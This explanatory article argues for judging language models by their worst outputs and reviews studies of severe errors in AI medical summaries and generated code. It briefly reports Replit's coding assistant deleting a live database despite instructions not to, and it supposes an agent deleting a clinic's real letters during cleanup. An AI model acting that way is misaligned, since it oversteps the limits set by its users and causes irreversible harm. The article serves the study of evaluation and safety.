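# Evaluating Language Models by Their Worst Outcomes in Medical Summarisation and Code Generation

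## Why average scores can hide dangerous errors

Tail evaluation judges a language model by its worst outputs rather than its average output. Developers usually test a model by running it on hundreds of cases, scoring each output and reporting the mean. The mean is a fair guide to the model's everyday usefulness, but a few dangerous outputs among thousands barely change it. It is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will omit a drug allergy from a patient's summary or write a script that wipes a database.

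Those two examples come from medical summarisation and code generation, which Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) studied side by side in *Prompt Risk Control*. The tasks are useful to compare because a doctor reading a summary may notice an error, while a computer simply runs the code.

### The two tasks and their test sets

Messages from American patients to their clinics through online portals rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, while phone calls fell by 6%. These figures come from a study of more than 8 billion contacts between patients and clinics, which NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, reported on in June 2026. Many such messages are long and rambling, and the summarisation task is to condense one into a short question that a doctor can read at a glance.

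MeQSum is the standard test set for summarising patients' medical questions. To build it, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *On the Summarization of Consumer Health Questions*, took 1,000 patient questions from a U.S. National Library of Medicine collection and had three medical experts summarise them under two rules. Each summary had to contain enough to find correct and complete answers to the original question, and it had to be as short as possible without breaking the first rule. A doctor then checked every summary. One patient, half-paralysed by a stroke, asks about "neuroaid", a product that keeps turning up in web searches, and whether the American drug regulator has approved anything that helps. The expert summary is "What are treatments for stroke paralysis, including neuroaid?"

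Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *FocusMed* that the average MeQSum question has about 59 words and the average summary has 10, which leaves very little room for error. On a question from a related test set, a model they had trained specifically for this task left out the name of the patient's drug, methotrexate. It also turned a question about whether the drug and the symptoms were connected into a general one about side effects.

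The coding counterpart is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 small Python tasks from crowd workers, and later checked and cleaned up 426 by hand. Each task has a description (usually one sentence), a reference solution (about seven lines on average) and three unit tests, which run the program on a given input and compare the result with the right answer. A generated program counts as correct if it passes all three tests.

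### Loss, tail and quantile

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is, where higher is worse. The *loss distribution* is the spread of losses across all the inputs a model will receive and all the outputs it may give to each. Its *tail* contains the highest losses, such as those of the worst 5% of outputs. A *severe failure* is an output that could cause serious harm if someone acted on it without correcting it. Studies differ on which outputs count as severe failures.

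A *quantile* is the loss that a stated share of outputs does not exceed. If the 95% quantile is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, then at most 5% of outputs have a loss above 2. The quantile is the same whether those losses are 3 or 10, but the average loss within the worst 5% of outputs, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is higher if they are 10.

### Two sources of variation

Losses vary for two reasons. Some inputs are harder than others, and a model can also give different outputs to the same input. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a loss $L$ and an input $x$:

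$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[L \mid x]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between inputs in their average loss. The second is the average variation between repeated outputs to one input.

Suppose two code generators each fail 10% of the time, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any task. Both have a mean loss of 0.1 and a total variance of 0.09, but the first generator's variance is all between tasks, and the second's is all between repeated runs of the same task. A test that runs each task once gives about the same score for both. A developer can find the tasks the first generator fails on and avoid using it for them. The second can fail on any task, so somebody has to check every program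 it writes.

Real models show both kinds of variation. Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs per MBPP problem from their largest model. At least one program passed for about 59% of the problems, but only about 17% of all the programs passed, and many of the "solved" problems had one or two successes in 80. That model is five years old and its scores are out of date, but newer models are still inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents (systems that take actions as well as write text) five times on each task. Where the software allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. Even at temperature zero, rounding effects and server load can change an output.

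Sampling many answers to each input can reveal rare failures that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models and counted an answer as harmful if an automatic judge gave it at least 0.75 out of 1. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. These percentages do not apply to patient messages, because the requests asked for help with wrongdoing, but a single answer per input is unlikely to show a rare failure in either setting.

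Prompt wording also matters, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats it as a separate component of the variance. An evaluator who tests one phrasing and deploys another has tested a somewhat different system.

### What a small failure rate means at scale

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Both would round to 100% on most score tables, but over a million uses the first fails 1,000 times and the second 10 times.

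A widely used system can reach a million uses within days. Epic, whose software holds the health records of about 140 million Americans, reported in early 2026 that clinicians use its AI summaries of patient charts more than 16 million times a month. At that volume, 99.9% reliability would mean 16,000 failures a month, and 99.999% would mean 160. These rates are illustrative, and only some of the failures would be severe. Angell and colleagues point out that even a one-in-a-million failure occurs about once a day on average in a system that handles a million requests a day.

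An ordinary test cannot distinguish such models. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman kept 500 cases for testing. On a test of that size, the 99.9% model would make no errors about 61% of the time.

### The case for looking at the tail

Some harms cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If no backup exists, correct programs written later will not restore the data. Similarly, later accurate summaries will not undo the harm to a patient who received a drug that an earlier summary should have warned against.

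An average score also obscures the harm to an individual patient by combining that patient's bad summary with the summaries that were fine. Errors aren't necessarily random, either. Kim and colleagues found that about 82% of one model's errors on a family of arithmetic problems were associated with a single value, the fraction 2/7. If errors in summaries of medical messages follow a similar pattern, the same kind of patient will repeatedly get bad summaries.

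The scores themselves also mostly do not measure harm. The usual score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with an expert's version. Leaving "methotrexate" out of a ten-word summary lowers the share of matching single words by a tenth, and so does leaving out "are". ROUGE can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman had people grade 50 summaries from each of two versions of a model. The version with the better ROUGE-1 score (44.16 against 42.77) got the worse human grade (37% against 46%).

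Unit tests are closer to what matters, but they have the same defect. A program that crashes harmlessly and a program that deletes the user's files each count as one failure, and a program with a hidden fault may count as a success. One MBPP task is to write code that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. Every solution from Austin and colleagues' best model removed all occurrences, but every solution passed because none of the three tests used a word containing the letter more than twice. When the team wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number with a fully passing solution fell from 33 to 29, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

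### If the loss measured harm, would the average be enough?

A serious objection is that the expected loss would already count rare disasters in full if the loss measured harm correctly. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-100,000 chance of a harm of size 100,000 adds as much as a certain harm of size 1. On this view, the problem is that ROUGE and pass/fail tests measure harm poorly. The solution is a better loss, and an evaluator who looks only at the worst 5% of outputs discards 95% of the evidence.

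Weighting errors by their harm can reveal dangerous failures that a plain count hides. Two imaginary summarisers, A and B, each handle a million messages. A produces 50,000 summaries with a minor flaw, such as a clumsy sentence that the doctor has to read twice, and 1,000 with a severe failure. B produces 150,000 with a minor flaw and 10 with a severe failure. A looks better by a plain count, with 51,000 flawed summaries to B's 150,010. But if each minor flaw has a harm of 1 and each severe failure a harm of 1,000, A's total harm is 1,050,000 and B's is 160,000. The weighted total shows that B is better without the need for a tail measure.

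But this ranking depends on the weight of 1,000. The models tie when a severe failure weighs about 101 times as much as a minor flaw, and A does better at lower weights. The table gives the harm per summary for three weights.

| Weight of a severe failure | Mean harm, A | Mean harm, B | Mean of worst 5%, A | Mean of worst 5%, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
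| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 20.98 | 1.20 |

B does better at every weight in the right-hand columns, and would at any weight above 1. An evaluator who is sure that a severe failure is worse than a minor flaw, but doesn't know how much worse, can therefore still rank the two models. However, the comparison leaves out two thirds of B's minor flaws because they fall outside the worst 5%. If the true weight were 10, B would have the better tail average despite doing more harm in total.

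Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, which in effect gives the expected harm, and subtracting the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, but it is hard to be sure these weights are right. With them, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%, though few people would trust the two equally with a hospital's records.

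There is also a mathematical reason to examine the worst outputs when estimates of frequency or harm are unreliable. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) sets out a known result: the average loss over the worst 5% of outputs equals the highest expected loss that reweighting all the outputs can produce, provided that no output's weight grows more than twentyfold and the total weight stays the same. Understating how often an output occurs affects an average in the same way as understating how harmful it is, so the result covers either mistake within those limits. It does not protect against a severe omission that the evaluator scored as harmless, because a loss of zero remains zero when multiplied by twenty.

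Even if everyone agrees on the weights, it may still be reasonable to care about the worst outcome for its own sake. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, tells people to choose the option with the best probability-weighted result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that a rational person may give weight to features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible result. Pettigrew replies in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020) that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) rejects both theories as inadequate.

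For a hospital, this dispute probably matters less than it seems to. If summariser A's failures are independent of one another, a million uses will nearly always produce between about 940 and 1,060 severe ones. The total is close to certain, so even a risk-averse manager faces little uncertainty about it. The dispute matters more if failures come in clusters, for instance when one faulty piece of code ends up in thousands of products, because the total is then harder to predict. It also matters more for an individual patient, who may rely on the summariser only once and can't average the risk over a million uses.

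From the patient's position, the strongest reason for tail measures may be fairness to the worst-off. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing CVaR as a measure of fairness. If a group makes up 5% of all cases, its average loss cannot be higher than the average of the worst 5%. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that this holds for any group of that size, even when nobody knows who belongs to it. A hospital could therefore limit the average harm to patients who write in a second language without recording who they are. The limit does not extend to much smaller groups or to any single patient. Limiting expected harm offers no such protection, however well the harms are weighted, because a gain for one patient can always cancel a loss for another.

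Some organisations don't allow that kind of cancelling. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint. They worry about an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They cite a similar approach in aviation, where the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and no airline can trade that against punctuality. Defenders of expected harm will rightly say that any limit above zero still puts a value on avoiding each disaster, since someone decided that a stricter limit was not worthwhile. But a hospital's doctors and managers can agree on "no more than 10 severe failures per million summaries" without first agreeing on how many clumsy sentences equal one missed allergy.

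## Severe errors in medical summaries and how often studies find them

Here is an invented message of the kind that clinics receive every day:

> My mum is 71 and she slipped on the back step on Sunday. Her knee is the size of a grapefruit. It isn't broken, they X-rayed it, but she can't sleep and the paracetamol isn't touching it. She's been on warfarin since the clot in her lung last spring and the clinic told her not to stop it. My neighbour swears by ibuprofen. How much can she take?

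A model condenses this to "How much ibuprofen can a 71-year-old take for a swollen knee?" The summary is short, grammatical and matches the daughter's question, but it omits the warfarin, which prevents blood clots and raises the risk of serious bleeding when taken with ibuprofen. A doctor who knew about the warfarin would most likely advise against ibuprofen altogether, but one who sees only the summary may reply with a dose.

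Leaving out the warfarin is an *omission*, which means the summary lacks relevant content from the source. A *hallucination* is content in the summary that the source does not support. "How much ibuprofen can a 71-year-old with arthritis take?" contains a hallucination because nobody mentioned arthritis. Losing a single word can also make a summary wrong. "Can a 71-year-old take ibuprofen now that her clinic has told her to stop warfarin?" drops the "not" before "to stop", and a doctor may conclude that the warfarin is no longer a concern.

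Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) count a lost negation as a hallucination in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) would call it an inaccuracy, because in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* they reserve "hallucination" for cases where the correct information appears nowhere in the source. The same mistake therefore raises the hallucination rate only in the first study.

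### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari and colleagues carried out what they believe is the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of medical consultations, mostly mock appointments with a family doctor. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, 450 in all, and most experiments tested a different prompt or workflow. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior doctor settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

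The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these were major. Negations made up 56 of the 191. Of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences, the doctors considered 1,712 (3.45%) relevant but missing from the notes, and 286 of these omissions were major. About 35% of the major omissions came from the part of the history that covers past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family background, which would have included the warfarin.

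These percentages make the errors look rarer than they are for a patient, who has a whole note on file. The average note has 29 sentences, and any of them can be wrong. The omission rate is also hard to interpret because its denominator is every sentence in the transcript, including remarks that no note should contain. A chattier consultation lowers the rate without making the note any better. Dividing by the number of notes avoids both problems:

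$$\frac{84 + 286}{450} \approx 0.82 \text{ major errors per note}$$

The average note therefore had 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions. These figures are approximate because the 450 notes appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. If the 370 major errors were spread randomly across the notes, about 56% of notes would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors were much more concentrated in some experiments than in others.

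The table shows how much the results varied with the prompt.

| How GPT-4 wrote the notes | Major hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions in 25 notes | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt, first version | 4 | 24 | 1.12 |
| Structured prompt with revised style rules | 1 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Listing the facts first, then writing | 25 | 47 | 2.88 |
| Filling in a fixed form, fourth version | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |

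Telling the model to list the facts before writing led to more than twice as many major errors as the first structured prompt. Major omissions with the fixed form fell from 61 in its first version to none in its fourth.

That zero offers limited reassurance because the team tested each prompt on only 25 notes. A prompt that caused a major omission in one of every 20 notes, on average, would still produce 25 notes without one about 28% of the time. The team also revised its prompts after seeing how earlier ones had done on the same transcripts, so part of the improvement may be specific to those conversations. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the first prompts they tested.

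Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the average human-written note has 1 error and 4 omissions. Notes from the fourth version of the fixed form did better on both counts, with 0.12 hallucinations and 2.16 omissions per note, including minor ones. The team also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians omitted less than the model but hallucinated slightly more, so notes written by doctors can also include things that nobody said. This second comparison is probably more reliable than the first, because the team graded both kinds of note by the same rules.

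### Low average harm with a few dangerous errors

Williams and colleagues randomly picked 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 summarise the doctor's note from each. Two emergency doctors in training checked every summary. Only 33 summaries had no errors, while 42 contained a hallucination and 47 left out something relevant. A senior emergency doctor then scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The mean was 0.57, between no potential for harm and mild distress or inconvenience.

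Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning that they could lead to permanent harm. One, which scored 6, gave the diagnosis as vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Another summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes, and another left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye, which can be a sign of a condition that destroys sight. These omissions scored 4 each. So two or three summaries in every hundred contained an error that could do permanent harm, and the mean score of 0.57 does not show this. The mean is also taken over errors rather than summaries, so it would have fallen if GPT-4 had made another fifty trivial errors.

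The true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers excluded patients whom the hospital admitted, as well as very long notes, which probably removed many of the cases in which a mistake would matter most. But the stroke diagnosis was one of fifteen hallucinations in which GPT-4 filled in details that had been blacted out for privacy, and a hospital using its own complete records would not have such gaps. The count also depends heavily on one doctor's judgement, because only one did the scoring. GPT-4 left out a concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol), which can destroy the liver, but that omission is not among the three.

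In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) collected 292 summaries that doctors at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, had written for patients going home. They had GPT-4o write its own version of each through Epic's records software. Eight clinicians, two to each pair, scored both versions without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors and the model.

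The clinicians also stated whether they would trust each summary for routine use. Both reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%) and none of the doctors'. Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of those twenty lacked the clinical course (the account of what happened to the patient in hospital), and a quarter lacked medication details. The median does not reflect these failures, and would almost certainly still be 14 if the nine rejected summaries had been blank.

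However, clinicians can reject a summary that has no severe errors. The same research group had earlier found that clinicians can often recognise AI writing, so some of them may have distrusted the style more than the content. The study could also have missed errors. The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they had no access to the patients' full records, which they would have needed to tell a plausible invention from a fact.

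The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, both November 2025 versions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Shiyan, China. Each model received a patient's earlier notes and wrote the record of a senior doctor's first ward round. This task goes beyond summarising because the record includes a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Three senior emergency doctors graded the models' records and the real ones without knowing who had written them. They used the same harm scale as Williams and colleagues, and the last row of the table counts records that scored 4 or more.

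| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality score, out of 25 | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Omissions per record | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| High-harm records, out of 256 | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek had the best mean quality score of the three models, so a hospital choosing on average quality would have picked it, even though it also had the most high-harm records. It scored well mainly because it was thorough about prognosis and about other conditions that might explain the symptoms, which outweighed its omissions in the total score.

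However, the difference in high-harm records may be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant p-value of 0.02, but a chi-square test on the counts in the table gives about 0.16. If all three were equally safe, differences at least this large would occur about one time in six. The evidence for the gap in omissions is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of errors rather than 15 records.

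The doctors also made significant mistakes. They confused milligrams with grams, which changes a dose a thousandfold. One copied "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart), and another recorded blood pressure drugs that the patient never received. The doctors fabricated information about as often as the models did.

### Severe omissions in medical advice

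The highest rates of potential harm come from a different task, recommending what to do for a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. A system fails severely if it recommends an action that could cause severe harm, or omits one whose absence could. Across 20 recent models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% if no action were recommended.

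These figures do not apply to summaries because they come from a test of advice. An adviser has to work out what the source doesn't say, whereas a summariser has to carry over what it contains. "Omission" in this test also means a failure to recommend something, rather than a failure to repeat something from the source, as it would in a summary.

Still, most of the severe errors in both tasks were omissions. They accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the advice and 77% of the major errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes (286 of 370). Only 17% of omissions in the notes were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations, but there were nine times as many omissions. A check that only looks for invented content would have missed most of the major errors in those notes.

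Every model also did worse when doctors had changed details of a case in ways that should not affect the advice. In a separate trial with 101 doctors, those with access to AI gave better advice than those without it, but they often left out good suggestions the model had made and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. The trial scored doctors on benefit and harm combined, so their results can't be compared directly with the rates of 2.9% and 24.6%.

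### Errors from tools already in use

In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note and the letter to the patient. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of its cases. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the damage. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

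MDedge quotes Wael Salloum, a co-founder of a company that sells clinical AI, on systems whose summaries said "no known drug allergies" for patients who had them. This is worse than leaving allergies out, because a doctor who finds no mention of them may ask, but "no known drug allergies" suggests that somebody already has.

Cases like these show that such errors reach patients, but not how often, because nobody has counted the notes without errors from the 27 scribes England's health service uses. The cases also come disproportionately from patients who read their own records and noticed something wrong. Patients are much more likely to notice a disease they don't have than the omission of a drug interaction they have never heard of.

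To measure how often errors occur, an evaluator needs to check many outputs from a live system. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues did this for an Epic summary tool in a group of seven hospitals and released a preprint in autumn 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and used an automatic detector to compare these with the records. The detector flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

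The researchers checked the detector behind that figure against doctors on 295 statements from just five summaries, and the two disagreed on about 3% of them. If all of those disagreements were false alarms, and the same held for the full set, roughly a quarter of the flags would be wrong. The summary of the findings also gives no severity grades, so the seven could include a misstated date as well as a wrong drug. The hallucination rate also doesn't cover omissions, which may be the larger risk with this tool because it drew on an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. When the tool wrote a second summary for the same patient, the two had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time, so a doctor who reads one good summary learns little about how good the next will be.

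### What doctors catch when they check

Hospitals usually require a doctor to review an AI draft before it enters the record, so the errors that matter most are those that remain after the review. Evidence on these errors is recent. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, reported in an October 2026 preprint. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge papers written with or without AI drafts. They could analyse 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those 58.

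They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no basis in the record, but caught only 6 of 22 cases in which the model had expanded an abbreviation wrongly. "MS" in a medical note can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate, and any of the three reads naturally once spelled out. A doctor is less likely to question a wrong expansion than an unsupported claim, because the doctor expects to find something in that place.

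So how much a review helps depends on the kind of error the model tends to make. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 drafts contain one severe error. Doctors would miss three or four of these errors if they caught them as often as they caught unsupported statements, but 14 or 15 if they caught them as often as they caught wrong abbreviations.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. However, the 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out such discrepancies in a few percent of cases, and the study covered only one department.

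A pilot at NYU Langone is consistent with the abbreviation finding. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that, in a test on 100 admissions, junior doctors changed less of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's polished output and overlook its mistakes, may explain this. If so, the amount of editing is a poor measure of quality, since doctors may leave a draft unedited either because it is right or because they didn't check it closely.

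This weakens the evidence from some of the more favourable studies. At Stanford, Grolleau and colleagues tested AI summaries on a hospital ward for ten weeks and concluded, as epocrates reports, that such tools could enter clinical care with "minimal safety risk". But physicians reported the safety outcomes, so those outcomes exclude any errors the physicians missed.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* has the strongest result in favour of AI. Twelve doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o-mini and half by clinicians, without knowing who wrote each one. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The gap matters to hospitals because it suggests that the ordinary summaries AI would replace are often poor. However, these approval rates reflect typical quality. In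 Groningen, typical summaries were equally good, but the model still produced more of the worst ones, and a high approval rate does not rule out the same pattern here.

### How little is known about summaries of patients' questions

Almost all of this evidence comes from clinical notes and discharge summaries. Very little of it covers the shorter task of condensing a patient's message into one question.

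The best direct evidence comes from *FAMESUMM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which several models each summarised 100 patient questions and three doctors judged the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if at least two doctors thought it was. GPT-3 produced 60 faithful summaries, and the best model, which the researchers had trained to be faithful, produced 76. When all three doctors had to agree, the numbers fell to 37 and 66. These models are long obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

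A more lasting problem is the definition of an unfaithful summary, which was one that contradicted the source or added something the source did not support. This definition doesn't cover omissions, so "How much ibuprofen can a 71-year-old take for a swollen knee?" counts as faithful. A small separate category covered summaries that were too vague. For example, one model wrote "What are the treatments for vomiting?" where the expert had written "What can I give my 8-month-old for constant vomiting?" A doctor would answer those two questions very differently. Nobody graded the errors by severity, so the best model's 24 unfaithful summaries could be anything from harmless to deadly.

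More recent work has mostly relied on automatic scores. Liu and colleagues reported that their FocusMed system made large gains in faithfulness on MeQSum, but they measured faithfulness with a version of SummaC, a program that estimates whether a summary is consistent with its source. Zhang and colleagues compared SummaC with their doctors' judgments and found a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is no relation. The other two faithfulness scores they tried had lower correlations, 0.17 and 0.07.

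Liu and colleagues' own examples show what such a score can miss. One patient had had flu-like symptoms for more than 13 days. FocusMed and a simpler model both replaced the duration with words like "prolonged" or "persistent". Both versions are consistent with the source, but they omit the number a doctor would use to judge whether this was still ordinary flu.

In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of medical summaries published up to June 2024. Only one study analysed the risk to patient safety, and only six systematically analysed the models' failures. Ten used automatic scores alone. Of the 18 studies that stated how many documents people had graded, ten used 50 or fewer.

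The exception was a study by Van Veen and colleagues, best known for reporting that models could outperform medical experts at summarising. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's AI summaries were as good as the experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. The experts' summaries were better in the remaining 19%, and the important question for a patient is how much better they were.

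Khoruzhaya and colleagues also examined 216 more recent publications and judged 89% to be at high risk of bias, mainly because they did not properly document their prompts, model versions and evaluation methods. Published hallucination rates, they found, ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure is the same as Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so part of that range may come from differences in what the studies counted.

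An evaluator also can't assume that error rates from clinical notes apply to patient messages summarised as short questions. A ten-word question has much less room for hallucinations than a 29-sentence note, but it leaves out most of the patient's message by design. Someone has to decide for each message which missing facts would have changed the doctor's answer.

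## Severe errors in generated code and how often studies find them

Tests catch some failures in generated code far more reliably than others. Suppose a clinic asks a coding model for a program that unpacks archives of scanned letters and files each letter under the right patient. The program could crash on the first archive. It could run but skip the last letter in every archive. It could file ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one overwrite files elsewhere on the server. It could depend on a software package that does not exist, whose name an attacker could register. Or the model, working as an agent with access to the clinic's systems, could delete the real letters while cleaning up after a test.

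The crash is usually the least dangerous of these errors because someone notices it straight away. The clinic loses an hour, and nobody relies on the program in the meantime. A skipped letter may go unnoticed until a patient misses a referral, and the clinic may learn about the security hole only after someone has exploited it. Deleted letters are as easy to notice as a crash, but by then the damage has happened.

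### Patches that pass the tests but are not good enough

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to judge whether patches that pass are good. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed.

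Not all of these patches were dangerous. The maintainers rejected some for wordy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and some because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. They date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

Newer models have faced a harder test, FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, each spending over 40 hours per task. The tasks were meant to measure whether the maintainers would merge a model's code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more "blocking" criteria. A patch that misses any of these criteria scores zero.

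Cognition compares eight models on the new version and the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the new version with 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra followed with 42.8%, and the other six scored between 17.7% and 28.6%. On the previous version, all eight scored within 11 points of one another. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Some criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a user reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, a thorough patch fixes it in both places. A patch that fixes only the reported bug will probably satisfy the user, so the other can remain for a long time.

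Patches that meet all the blocking criteria earn a weighted score for their other qualities, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. A patch that scores zero would not necessarily do harm, because the blocking criteria cover design as well as correctness.

Counting the share of tests passed can be even more misleading. In a trial in *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent attempted five problems from SWE-benchVerified. Its patches passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, but only one patch fully solved its problem. Five problems are too few to estimate how often this happens.

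Agents can also write tests, but their tests may not catch such faults. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, had agents write tests for existing code, then replaced that code with a stub that did nothing and ran the tests again. Good tests should fail on the stub. One task involved a program that processes incoming emails. GPT-5.4 tested it on messages that the program had already seen and should therefore ignore, so the stub passed. The agents generally tested the actions the code should take, and rarely checked that it left other things unchanged.

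The same benchmark includes 70 tasks in which an agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour. If only tests had counted, every model would have scored between 60% and 80%. The models' rates of meeting all the essential requirements, such as removing code that was no longer needed, were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

### Security flaws in working code

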